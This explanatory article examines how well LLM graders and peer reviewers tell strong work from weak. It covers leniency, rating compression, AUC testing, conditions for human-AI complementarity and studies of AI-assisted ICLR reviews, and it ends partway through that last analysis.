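# Human review of AI-written evaluations: how far it restores the ability to tell good work from bad

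## What can go wrong when a model does the judging, and what a human reviewer can add

Language models (LLMs) are programs trained on text that can write a review, grade or rating on request. Schools use them to mark essays, and scientists use them when reviewing one another's papers. Often the model drafts an evaluation, and a human reviewer decides what to do with the draft and remains responsible for the verdict. Some models have little discrimination, which in the statistical sense means the ability to give better work higher scores than worse work. Much of what the reviewer can contribute concerns this ability.

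Suppose a reviewer for a machine-learning conference has to rate two papers. The weak one compares its method with a single badly tuned rival and draws a conclusion that the experiment cannot support. The strong one correctly proves a result that the field had wanted for years. The reviewer asks a language model to assess both, and for each it writes a fluent page of strengths and weaknesses and gives a rating of 6 out of 10. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a 6 means "marginally above the acceptance threshold". The two papers are invented, but the matching ratings follow a pattern that *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reports from a model reviewing ICLR submissions alone.

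How much harm the two sixes do depends on what the evaluation is for. A conference with room for a fixed number of papers needs a ranking, so it hardly matters whether the scores are high or low overall. With a pass mark, the level matters a great deal, because one point can decide the outcome. Authors and students want feedback on which parts are weak and how weak they are. Conference reviews serve more than one of these purposes. ICLR asks its reviewers to recommend accepting or rejecting the paper, and to write comments that help authors improve it even if it is rejected.

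### Leniency, compression and lost discrimination

An evaluator is lenient if its scores are too high on average. It shows rating compression if it uses only a narrow part of the scale, whatever the quality of the work, and lost discrimination if it no longer gives better work higher scores. All three problems are present in the two sixes, which makes them easy to confuse, so the table separates them using invented scores for five papers. The top row is the reference standard, which is the independent judgement or known answer used to test an evaluator. The pass mark is 6.

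| Evaluator | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Pairs of papers in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Lenient only | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Compressed only | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Undiscriminating only | 5 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Always 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 of 10 (all tied) |

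A conference that wanted the best two papers could use either the lenient or the compressed evaluator, since both rank D and E highest. If it used the pass mark instead, the lenient evaluator would pass four papers when only two deserve it, and the compressed evaluator would pass none. The undiscriminating evaluator passes the right number of papers, but it passes B instead of D. Anyone who checked only the distribution of its scores would find nothing wrong, because it gives the same set of scores as the reference, but to the wrong papers.

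A simple formula shows why some of these faults are easier to repair than others. Write *q* for a paper's reference score and *q̄* for the average reference score. An evaluator's score is then

*s* = *m* + *b*(*q* − *q̄*) + *e*,

where *m* is the evaluator's average score, *b* is how far the score moves when quality moves by one point, and *e* is error unrelated to quality. Leniency is an *m* above *q̄*, and subtracting the difference removes it. In the compressed row *b* is 0.2 and *e* is zero, so stretching the scores fivefold around their average recovers the reference exactly. Discrimination depends on how large *b* is relative to the typical size of *e*. Once *b* is near zero, no rescaling helps, because the scores no longer carry the information. Someone has to look at the papers again.

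In practice, compressing the scores tends to make an evaluator somewhat worse at telling good work from bad. If the form accepts only whole numbers, the compressed evaluator's scores become 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and paper D, which deserves to pass, ties with two papers that do not.

Psychologists worked out most of these distinctions for human raters long before language models existed. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, separated effects on the level of scores from effects on their spread. They also warned against equating restriction of range with central tendency, which is bunching around the midpoint. Raters can also bunch around a generous score, which harms decisions at least as much. An evaluator that always gives a 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 is close to this case. Wolfe and Chiu (1997), in *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model*, put the common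 rater effects on three continua: accuracy to randomness, harshness to leniency, and centrality to extremism. These correspond fairly closely to the failures in the table.

Two common measures in the older literature can also mislead. Many researchers measured leniency by comparing the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. As Saal and colleagues pointed out, this assumes that average performance belongs at the midpoint, but employers select and train their staff to perform above it. A conference that attracts strong submissions should likewise have a high average. Researchers also often took a small standard deviation as a sign that a rater fails to tell people apart. This check would miss the undiscriminating row, which has the same standard deviation as the reference standard. It can also wrongly flag an accurate rater, since five papers of nearly equal quality should get nearly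 equal scores.

Which failure deserves most attention therefore depends on how the scores are used. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) makes the same point about essay marking, where a grader's severity determines who crosses a placement threshold, while compression distorts the strengths and weaknesses reported to a student. Human review might correct one of these failures without correcting another.

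### Three arrangements, and three things to do with a suggestion

In fully automated evaluation, the model's score or text is used without any human changes. In unassisted review, the traditional arrangement, a person judges without any model output. In assisted review, a person uses a model's output but gives the final judgement. Sharma and colleagues stress that researchers should not take assisted reviews as evidence about the model itself, because a human chose which rating to submit.

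A suggestion is any score, text or recommendation from the model, which the reviewer can accept, edit or ignore. In the example, accepting means entering the 6. Editing might mean lowering it to 4, or keeping the 6 and rewriting the list of weaknesses. Ignoring means judging the paper as if the model had produced nothing.

These categories are not clear-cut. A reviewer can spend an hour improving the model's prose without changing its rating, which may give the authors better feedback but leaves the ranking of papers unchanged. Other reviewers reach their own verdict first and ask the model only to expand their notes. This is nominally assisted review, although the model did not affect the score. A reviewer who has already seen the model's score may also be unable to judge the paper independently of it.

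### The condition for a person to add anything

A reviewer who accepts every suggestion reproduces the model's judgments, including its errors, while one who ignores them all is in effect reviewing unassisted. For the combination to do better than the model alone, the reviewer must know something that the model's output lacks and use that knowledge where the model is wrong.

A reviewer who suspects the model of being generous might take two points off each of the two papers it scored 6. That reduces the leniency but leaves the papers tied at 4. Because the model's scores are identical, the final scores can separate the papers only if the reviewer changes them by different amounts. A reviewer who knows that the rival method works well when properly tuned can lower the weak paper to 3 and, if they also recognise what the proof achieves, raise the strong paper to 8.

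If a human reviewer is expected to add knowledge, it should be possible to say where that knowledge comes from. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reports that earlier theorists advise against assuming a benefit just because a human and a model work together. They ask for a concrete source, such as access to different information, different objectives or a different model of the world. In peer review, that source might be experience with a dataset whose labels are known to be unreliable. A reviewer who knows little about the subject and has only ten minutes for the review may have no such source.

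The condition can be stated exactly when verdicts are simply right or wrong. In an example with 100 papers, each paper deserves either acceptance or rejection. The model and the reviewer first judge each paper separately. The reviewer then sees the model's verdict and gives a final one.

| Who was right at first | Papers | Final verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model | 18 | 14 |
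| Only the reviewer | 12 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |

The model alone gets 78 papers right (60 that the reviewer also gets right, plus 18 that the reviewer gets wrong), and the reviewer alone gets 72 (the same 60, plus 12 that the model gets wrong). Together they get 84. When the two agree, their shared verdict is final, so any gain comes from the 30 disagreements. The reviewer overrides the model in 14 of these, rightly in 10 and wrongly in 4, for a net gain of 6 over the model alone. In the other 16, the reviewer defers to the model, rightly in 14 and wrongly in 2, for a net gain of 12 over the reviewer alone.

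*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a human-AI team making fewer errors than either member alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that, if the final verdict follows the human and the model wherever they agree, complementarity occurs if and only if two conditions hold. The first, Human Correction, is that the human's justified overrides of the model outnumber mistaken ones. The second, Algorithmic Correction, is that the human's justified concessions to the model outnumber mistaken ones.

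Human Correction determines whether it is worth having a person check the model, while Algorithmic Correction determines whether that person should see the model's output at all. A reviewer could meet one condition without meeting the other.

Frequent disagreement with the model does not by itself improve the results. If the reviewer had settled the 30 disagreements by tossing a coin, they would on average have got 6 of the 12 and 9 of the 18 right, for a total of 75, which is worse than accepting every suggestion.

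The model and the reviewer were both wrong on the same ten papers. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, call such cases shared blind spots. The more of them there are, the less any rule for choosing between two verdicts can achieve. Their analysis covers rules that combine the two answers using each side's confidence. A reviewer might still go back to the paper because of something in the model's text and find an answer that neither had at the start. Ratings also leave more room for adjustment than verdicts do, since a reviewer who would have given a 3 can settle on a 4 after reading a good point in the model's review.

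### Automation bias and anchoring

Even a reviewer who knows enough to judge the work may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little checking. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from earlier research on automation, covers two kinds of error. A reviewer commits an omission error by missing a flaw because the model's review did not mention it, and a commission error by adopting a wrong suggestion. Language models may make both more likely because they give reasons along with the score. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* notes that a fluent explanation can make advice seem more credible even when the reasoning behind it is weak.

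Even a reviewer who checks a model's score can be anchored by it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described how people estimate numbers by starting from an available value and adjusting it. This usually works well, but people typically adjust too little. Suppose the model gives a paper a 6, and a reviewer who would have given it *r* without help moves only a fraction *w* of the way from 6 to *r*. The final score is then 6 + *w*(*r* − 6). If *w* is 0.4 and the model gives two papers a 6 when they deserved 3 and 8, their final scores are 4.8 and 6.8, so a gap of five points shrinks to two. The order is still right if the same person scores both papers and adjusts by the same fraction each time. It can be wrong if different people score them, such as when one reviewer accepts the model's 6 for a poor paper and a colleague who never saw the model's score gives a better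 paper a 5.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error. Campagner and colleagues list self-anchoring, in which people keep their own wrong answer even though the model has offered the right one. A reviewer trained only to distrust the model could easily make this error.

### How conference peer review works

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from machine-learning conferences. Each paper typically goes to three or four reviewers, who write comments, give an overall rating and state how confident they are in it. The ICLR scale that Sharma and colleagues reproduce has six values (1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10), with the acceptance threshold between 5 and 6. ICLR allows reviewers to use language models as writing assistants but holds them fully responsible for whatever appears under their name.

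Authors then reply to the reviews. In the discussion that follows, reviewers can see one another's assessments and change their ratings. In 2026, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, gave reviewers only four weeks and authors only five days to respond. The area chair, a more senior researcher, writes a metareview that summarises the reviews and discussion and recommends a decision. At ICLR, senior area chairs oversee several area chairs, try to keep their standards consistent and help settle borderline papers.

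Having several reviewers reduces the effect of a single careless one. Suppose four reviewers would each give a weak paper a 3 and a strong paper an 8. If one of them instead submits a model's 6 for both, the averages become 3.75 and 7.5, and the gap shrinks by a quarter. Luck matters more near the acceptance threshold. Suppose four careful readers would each give two equally good papers a 5. If one paper happens to get a reviewer who submits a model's 6, it averages 5.25 and ranks above the other. The area chair can discount that review, but only after noticing that it gives little support for its score.

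ICLR also keeps rejected papers public, along with their reviews and final ratings. The public records of NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) consist mostly of accepted papers, so ICLR is a much better place to study how reviewers score weak work.

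## Testing whether the model alone can tell good work from bad

A conference or university can measure a model's discrimination before any reviewer relies on its output. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a reference standard that the model did not influence.
2. Sample work from the whole range of quality, including work that is plainly weak.
3. Have the model score every item alone, with nobody changing the result.
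4. Compute the average score at each quality level, the AUC and the spread of the scores.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen weak one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every good item above every weak one gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so leniency does not change the AUC, and compression lowers it only if it creates ties.

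### Choosing a reference standard

Human ratings that are independent of the model being tested are hard to find. If reviewers used a language model when they wrote their ratings, the tested model's agreement with them may only show that two models agree. Older ratings avoid this problem, but the papers and their reviews may be in the model's training data. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, used 1,441 papers from NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023, which people reviewed mostly before ChatGPT appeared. As a safeguard, they asked the model whether it had seen each paper, but models cannot reliably report what was in their training data. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, instead used 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, which postdate the training data of all three models they tested. They also removed the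 decisions from the files and switched off web search. However, some of the human reviewers of these submissions were probably using models themselves.

The easiest standard to obtain is the rating of one held-out reviewer, a person whose rating the testers set aside to compare with the model's. A single rating reflects one person's taste and mistakes, so even a perfect evaluator would often disagree with it. Held-out reviewers are more useful when testers score them against the same standard as the model, because this gives a human AUC to compare with the model's.

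Final decisions are easy to collect in large numbers, but Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez point out that they also depend on discussion, limited space and the conference's criteria. Luck also plays a large part. Zhu and colleagues cite a NeurIPS experiment which suggested that a second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers the first one accepted. Using decisions to compare a model with human reviewers also favours the humans, because the area chair saw their ratings before deciding.

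An expert panel averages out some individual error, provided the experts agree to begin with. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five experienced markers at Durham University graded the same sets of short physics essays. Spearman's rank correlation between pairs of markers averaged 0.054, on a scale where 1 means two markers put the work in the same order, 0 means their orders are unrelated and −1 means one order reverses the other.

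They also estimated the reliability of one marker, meaning the share of the variation in marks that reflects differences between the essays, at 0.035. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of *k* markers is

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which gives about 0.15 for five markers. A perfect evaluator's marks would then correlate with the panel's average at only about √0.15, or 0.39.

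Testers can avoid disputes about quality by using work with known flaws. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) inserted contradictions into 257 papers, producing 1,164 altered versions, and checked whether automated reviews mentioned them. This measures only one skill, since a paper can be free of contradictions and still not be worth publishing. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. In a sample of 50, people judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. The best system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in papers' main claims. When it reviewed real papers that their authors had withdrawn, it raised a problem similar to the one the authors gave in only 26% of cases. However, most of those papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, and the system was built for machine learning.

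The average of several reviewers who worked without a model is probably the best compromise for ranking conference papers. A known-answer test is also useful because it can catch a model that gives plausible ratings without checking the argument.

### Choosing the sample and the instructions

If a sample contains little weak work, it is hard to tell whether the model can recognise it. Zhu and colleagues found 2,670 accepted papers but only 154 rejected ones in the public NeurIPS 2022 records, so they took 300 accepted and 150 rejected papers rather than sampling at random. From ICLR they took 500 rejected papers, 300 posters, 100 from the top quarter of accepted papers and all 91 from the top 5%.

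Rejected papers that are public can also be unusually good. NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected submissions only if the authors agree, and Teo and colleagues suspect that authors agree more readily when the paper was nearly accepted. ICLR makes even its weakest submissions public, and the system Teo and colleagues designed gave its lowest scores to rejected ICLR papers. A tester who used only NeurIPS or ICML papers might have underestimated how well the system recognises weak work.

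The sample can also be too easy. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) kept only papers on which reviewers largely agreed, then took the top, middle and bottom 2.5% by average rating. This makes the quality labels more trustworthy, but it leaves out the papers that divide reviewers, where a conference most needs help. An AUC that compares only the best and worst papers will be higher than one that compares papers near the acceptance threshold, so testers should compute the AUC separately for each pair of neighbouring quality levels.

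The instructions given to the model can greatly change its ratings. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, with three sets of instructions. With no example papers to compare against, it gave 66% of submissions an 8 and 31% a 6. When told to be a tough evaluator, it gave 73% a 6 and only 7% an 8. These percentages imply that the average rating fell from about 7.3 to 5.8, close to the human average of 5.70 for the full set of papers. The stricter instructions removed most of the leniency, but the model then gave nearly three-quarters of the papers the same score. Testers should choose the instructions using a separate batch of papers, because otherwise they may pick wording that happens to suit the test set.

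The number of papers also matters. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.64 from 100 good and 100 weak papers has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08. With 20 of each, the margin is about ±0.17, so the result is compatible with guessing.

### Working out the AUC

Testers can compute the AUC from the scores by comparing every good paper with every weak one. A hundred good papers and a hundred weak ones make 10,000 pairs. Each pair counts as 1 if the good paper has the higher score, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average across all pairs.

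If only averages and standard deviations are available, a formula gives an estimate. Let the separation *d* be the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. Then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. To see why, take a random good paper and a random weak one and subtract their scores. The difference averages *d* standard deviations. Its own standard deviation is √2 times that of a single score, because the variances of two independent scores add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero.

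The formula assumes that scores in both groups are normally distributed (bell-shaped) with the same standard deviation, and that ties are rare enough to ignore. If the standard deviations differ, the gap between the averages should instead be divided by √(σ₁² + σ₂²) before applying Φ. Counting pairs is safer on scales with only a few possible values.

The table applies the formula to three invented evaluators. The last column gives the result if they can use only whole numbers, with ties counting half.

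| Evaluator | Average, weak papers | Average, good papers | Standard deviation | Separation | AUC | AUC after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Model A | 6.4 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 6.45 | 6.75 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Nearly all of both models' scores fall between 5.5 and 7.5, so on a histogram both would look like poor judges. Model B has the narrower spread, but it ranks papers slightly better than the human does. Its gap of 0.3 points is small on a ten-point scale but large compared with the variation in its own scores.

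Rescaling fixes Model B's scores. If its score is *s*, then 5.5 + (*s* − 6.6) × 2/0.3 gives weak papers an average of 4.5 and good ones 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.33. Rescaling Model A the same way stretches its scores by a factor of ten, which also raises their standard deviation to 4. Its averages now match the human's, but about 40% of the weak papers still score above the midpoint between the two groups' averages, and the AUC is still 0.64.

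Rounding does more damage to Model B's scores than to the others'. About 40% of weak papers and 89% of good ones round to a 7, and almost all the rest round to a 6, so around 42% of the pairs tie. Rescaling the scores later cannot separate the tied papers. A conference can avoid this by asking for decimals or a score out of 100, if the model uses the finer steps.

### Results on conference papers

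In 2025, researchers mostly found that models' ratings were inflated and varied fairly little. Li and colleagues had five then-current models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate 1,683 papers. The models' ratings were high and close together, especially for borderline and weak papers, much like the GPT-4o ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected. The human ratings necessarily separated the three quality groups cleanly, because the researchers had used those ratings to define the groups.

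The written comments are more informative. Li and colleagues counted the scientific concepts in each list of weaknesses as a rough measure of how detailed the criticism was. The count was 50% higher for weak ICLR 2025 papers than for good ones in human reviews, but only 5.7% higher in GPT-4o's reviews.

Zhu and colleagues reported that GPT-5-mini rated their 1,441 papers 6.86 on average, compared with 5.70 for human reviewers. Most of the inflation was at the bottom of the scale. ICLR papers that people had rated 3.5 on average got about 2.5 points more from the model, while those rated 7.5 got about 0.3 less. The four-point gap in human ratings thus shrank to about 1.2 points.

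The model rated 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers as acceptable. However, this count used a cut-off of 5, which is below ICLR's own acceptance threshold, so it mostly reflects leniency. The ratings rose somewhat with quality, so they preserved some of the ranking, but the published averages do not show how much.

In August 2026, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez published a test of three much stronger models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They used 100 rejected ICLR 2026 papers, 100 accepted as posters and 100 chosen for talks, a higher distinction. The three groups covered similar topics. Each model reviewed every paper once, using the permitted ratings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

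| Evaluator | Median, rejected | Median, posters | Median, talks | Rejected vs posters | Posters vs talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 | Separated | Separated |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Separated | Not separated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Separated | Not separated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 | Separated | Not separated |

All three models separated accepted from rejected papers, meaning that the difference in their ratings was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini was lenient and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, but it still rated accepted papers higher as a group. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10, although human reviewers gave both.

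This looks like real progress since 2025, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the models, papers, instructions and rating scales all differ from those in the earlier studies. A very small *p*-value also shows only that a difference is unlikely to be chance, and a large sample can produce one even when the groups overlap heavily. The paper does not report an AUC, and readers cannot calculate one from its test statistics because these do not fit the stated group sizes.

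The models may have failed to separate posters from talks because they cannot recognise outstanding papers. They may also hold useful information that is lost because the form's permitted ratings are two points apart, as happened to Model B after rounding. The human average could fall between those ratings, at 5.33 for example, because it combined several reviewers. The choice of talks also partly reflects the human ratings. Asking the models to give finer scores or to compare pairs of papers directly would help distinguish between these explanations.

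The way a system uses its model also affects the ranking. Teo and colleagues compared four automated reviewing systems on ICLR 2025 papers. Their own system, which reads the main text in three passes using Claude Sonnet 4, had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with human scores. A simpler system, which cuts long papers short and uses a GPT model, had a correlation of about zero. Not every system gives a score, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 infer one from the text of each review. These correlations therefore reflect the written criticism more than the systems' own ratings.

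### Results on essays and exam answers

OpRaise, a research project at several British universities, published *AI in University Assessment* in May 2026. *AI in University Assessment* compared the official marks for 761 psychology essays from three universities with marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The three models' combined mark had a Spearman correlation with the human marks of 0.65 at Cambridge, 0.50 at Nottingham and 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan.

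Every model's marks were less spread out than the human marks, with a spread ranging from 0.47 of the human spread, for Gemini at Cambridge, to 0.82, for Claude at Nottingham. Essays that people had marked at 75 out of 100 typically got several points less from the models, and those marked at 50 got several points more. OpRaise tried 27 combinations of instructions per model, some of which described the expected distribution of marks and warned against this bias, but even the best ones did not remove it.

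A co-author, Alexandru Marcoci, told the University of Cambridge that AI "assigns middling marks to all submissions". His description fits the level of the marks better than their order. The marks were most compressed at Cambridge, where the combined mark also ranked the essays best. Rescaling might therefore help a lot there and much less at Manchester Metropolitan. It would not correct the models' tendency, also found by OpRaise, to give higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary. Human marks had almost no relationship with these features.

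Yeadon and colleagues found that how well models rank physics work depends strongly on the task. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On 771 university exam answers, marked without a reference solution, the models' marks correlated with human marks at 0.61 to 0.69. On scientific plots, the correlations were above 0.83. Older language models, not students, wrote the exam answers, so the correlations could well be lower on students' answers.

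Before seeing any marked examples, the models scored the essays about 14 marks lower on average than the human markers did. The examples raised the models' average from 52.4 to 64.0, close to the human average of 66.3, and made their marks less spread out than the human ones. The average error fell to between 3 and 6 marks, but the rank correlation with the human marks stayed near zero. Giving every essay 66 would also have produced a small error, so the small error doesn't show that the models could tell good essays from bad. But the near-zero correlation is only weak evidence that they couldn't, because the human markers hardly agreed with one another either.

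Leniency varies just as much. The models in the Durham study marked essays harshly, but Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes research by Cardiff University, with the University of Melbourne, in which AI tended to be more generous than human markers. Two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. Their overall marks were fairly close to the human ones on average, but their marks for individual criteria differed considerably. A university cannot assume that a correction that worked elsewhere will suit its own essays.

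Vals AI's *SAGE*, a benchmark in which models grade handwritten mathematics, includes newer models. On 8 October 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy, at 56.1%. Three newer models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored between 51.9% and 53.7%, about the same as the older Claude Opus 4.5, at 52.1%. Newer models are evidently not always better graders. But the benchmark reports accuracy, which does not show how well the models rank the work.

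### Human ratings are noisy too

Since human reviewers disagree so much, it may seem unfair to judge a model by their ratings. Errors in the reference standard do lower the measured AUC. Suppose a fraction *p* of the papers in each group carry the wrong label, and these mistakes are unrelated to the evaluator's scores. Then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − 2*p*)(true AUC − 0.5).

If a fifth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect evaluator scores an AUC of only 0.80. In the invented example, the human rater drops from 0.83 to 0.70 and Model A from 0.64 to 0.58. A low AUC alone may therefore reflect errors in the labels more than weakness in the model. But both evaluators are scored against the same labels, so random mislabelling cannot explain why the model does worse than the human. This is the main reason to include held-out reviewers in the test. Their ratings must not be used to set the labels,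 or the comparison will favour them.

Noise in human marks can also make an accurate model look compressed. Human marks vary because essays differ in quality and because markers make mistakes. A perfect marker's marks would vary only with quality, so they would have a smaller spread. If a share *r* of the variance in human marks reflects quality, the perfect marker's spread is √*r* times the human one. For a perfect marker to show Claude's ratio of 0.82 at Nottingham, *r* would have to be 0.67, which is believable. Gemini's 0.47 at Cambridge would require an *r* of 0.22, meaning that nearly four-fifths of the variance in official Cambridge marks was error. Noise might explain much of the compression at Nottingham, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it at Cambridge.

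The same reasoning applies to the best and worst essays. Some essays that people marked at 75 received that mark because the marker was generous, so even a perfect evaluator would give them a little less on average.

Human errors have the advantage of differing from person to person, so averaging several people's ratings reduces them. If all the variation within each group in the invented example were independent error, averaging four human raters would halve the standard deviation and raise the AUC from 0.83 to 0.97. The real gain would be smaller, because papers within a group differ in quality and reviewers make some of the same mistakes.

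Averaging models seems to help much less. When OpRaise had three models each mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, each model's marks barely changed, and the models agreed with one another more closely than with the human markers. For the exam answers in the Durham study, the average of five models had a rank correlation of 0.696 with the human marks, compared with 0.690 for the best single model. A conference can reduce noise in human ratings by recruiting more reviewers, but running the model again will mostly repeat the same mistakes.

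## What happened to scores when conference reviewers used language models

ICLR's public records include each review and its final rating, but not whether a language model helped the reviewer or what it suggested. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues at Cornell University estimated from the wording of each review whether a model had helped to write it, and then compared the ratings. Their data cover more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and from ICML in 2025. About 74,000 come from ICLR, and these matter most because they include rejected papers.

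### Identifying the assisted reviews

Models and people use some words at different rates, and a method developed by Liang and colleagues turns this into an estimate. It treats a text as a mixture of sentences from a human source and a model source. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the human source produces sentence *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the model source does, the estimated share of model-written text is the value of α between 0 and 1 that maximises

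Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*xᵢ*) + α*Q*(*xᵢ*)],

where the sum runs over all the sentences. Both probabilities come from word counts, in human-written text for *P* and in a model's paraphrases of that text for *Q*. Sharma and colleagues counted a review as assisted if α was above 0.15.

Suppose the only evidence is one adjective, which appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of model sentences. If it appears in two of a review's 50 sentences, or 4%, then 0.01(1 − α) + 0.10α = 0.04, so α is 0.33 and the review counts as assisted. If it appeared only once, α would be 0.11 and the review would count as unassisted. The real method uses many words, so its estimates are steadier, but one review is still a short text. *The Review Lottery* (2026) describes it as a corpus-level method, meant for large collections, and quotes Liang and colleagues' estimate that models had substantially modified 10.6% of the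 sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews.

The word counts are also limited because they come from abstracts of computer science papers, not reviews. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o wrote the model's half of the text, so the method may miss reviewers who used Claude or Gemini.

Other researchers have used detectors that classify each review directly. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used the commercial detector GPTZero on ICLR 2024 reviews and subtracted the false-positive rate measured on earlier years. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports results from Pangram, a company that sells a detector. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used two detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on every year up to ICLR 2027, whose reviews became public in November 2026.

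| Share of ICLR reviews | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, α above 0.15 | 15.5% | 26.7% | – | – |
| GPTZero | 15.8% | – | – | – |
| MELD | 6.1% | 17.8% | 44.6% | 62.7% |
| GigaCheck | 5.8% | 15.9% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Pangram, fully AI-generated | – | – | 21% | – |
| Pangram, any AI involvement | – | – | Over 50% | – |

Assistance was already common in 2024 and probably grew quickly afterwards, but the detectors' estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of almost four. Gusev's tests on texts of known origin explain part of the gap. MELD flagged all 5,000 reviews that models had written from the paper, but also 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. GigaCheck flagged just 7.7% of the polished reviews but missed about a third of the fully generated ones. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 other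 detectors and found that most struggled to catch fully generated reviews without also flagging human-written ones.

Reviewers' own accounts also suggest widespread use of language models. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed 1,311 reviewers after ICML 2026, and 50.5% said they had used a model at some point in the process. Among reviewers the conference had forbidden to use one, 22.5% said they had done so.

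Some of the model wording in ICLR's 2025 reviews came from the conference itself. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial in which a system of language models gave reviewers suggestions for improving more than 20,000 reviews, about half the total. Of the reviewers who received this feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, adopting 12,222 suggestions in all. A reviewer who did no more than follow the conference's advice could therefore have exceeded the 15% threshold.

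### Comparing ratings of the same paper

Sharma and colleagues began with a regression:

rating = β₀ + β₁*L* + β₂*T* + β₃*LT* + research area,

where *L* is 1 if the paper itself seems to be model-assisted and *T* is 1 if the review does. β₂ is how much higher assisted reviews rate human-written papers, and β₃ is any extra kindness they show to model-assisted papers. At ICLR, β₂ was 0.25 points and β₃ was 0.38. It looked as though models, or the people using them, favoured papers that models had helped to write.

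This reading assumes that assisted and unassisted reviewers in the same research area judged equally good papers of each type. Comparing reviews of the same paper avoids that assumption. Sharma and colleagues found 10,945 ICLR papers with at least one review of each kind and subtracted each paper's average unassisted rating from its average assisted rating. The difference averaged 0.244 points for human-written papers and 0.340 for the 405 model-assisted ones. The extra leniency toward model-assisted papers was therefore about 0.10 points, down from 0.38 in the earlier comparison, and the *p*-value of 0.058 is only weak evidence that it exists.

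To find out whether quality made a difference, they used the rating from one randomly chosen unassisted review of each paper as the measure of its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. On papers rated 3 or lower by this measure, assisted ratings were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unassisted ones. On better papers the two were about equal. Assisted ratings therefore rose less steeply with quality than unassisted ones.

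Assisted reviewers were lenient toward weak papers in general, which explains most of their apparent favouritism toward model-assisted papers. These papers made up 6.2% of the lowest quality group but only 2.2% of the highest, so they benefited from the leniency more often. Among accepted ICLR papers, assisted reviews of human-written work gave scores 0.05 points lower. The differences were also close to zero at NeurIPS, where nearly all the available papers had been accepted.

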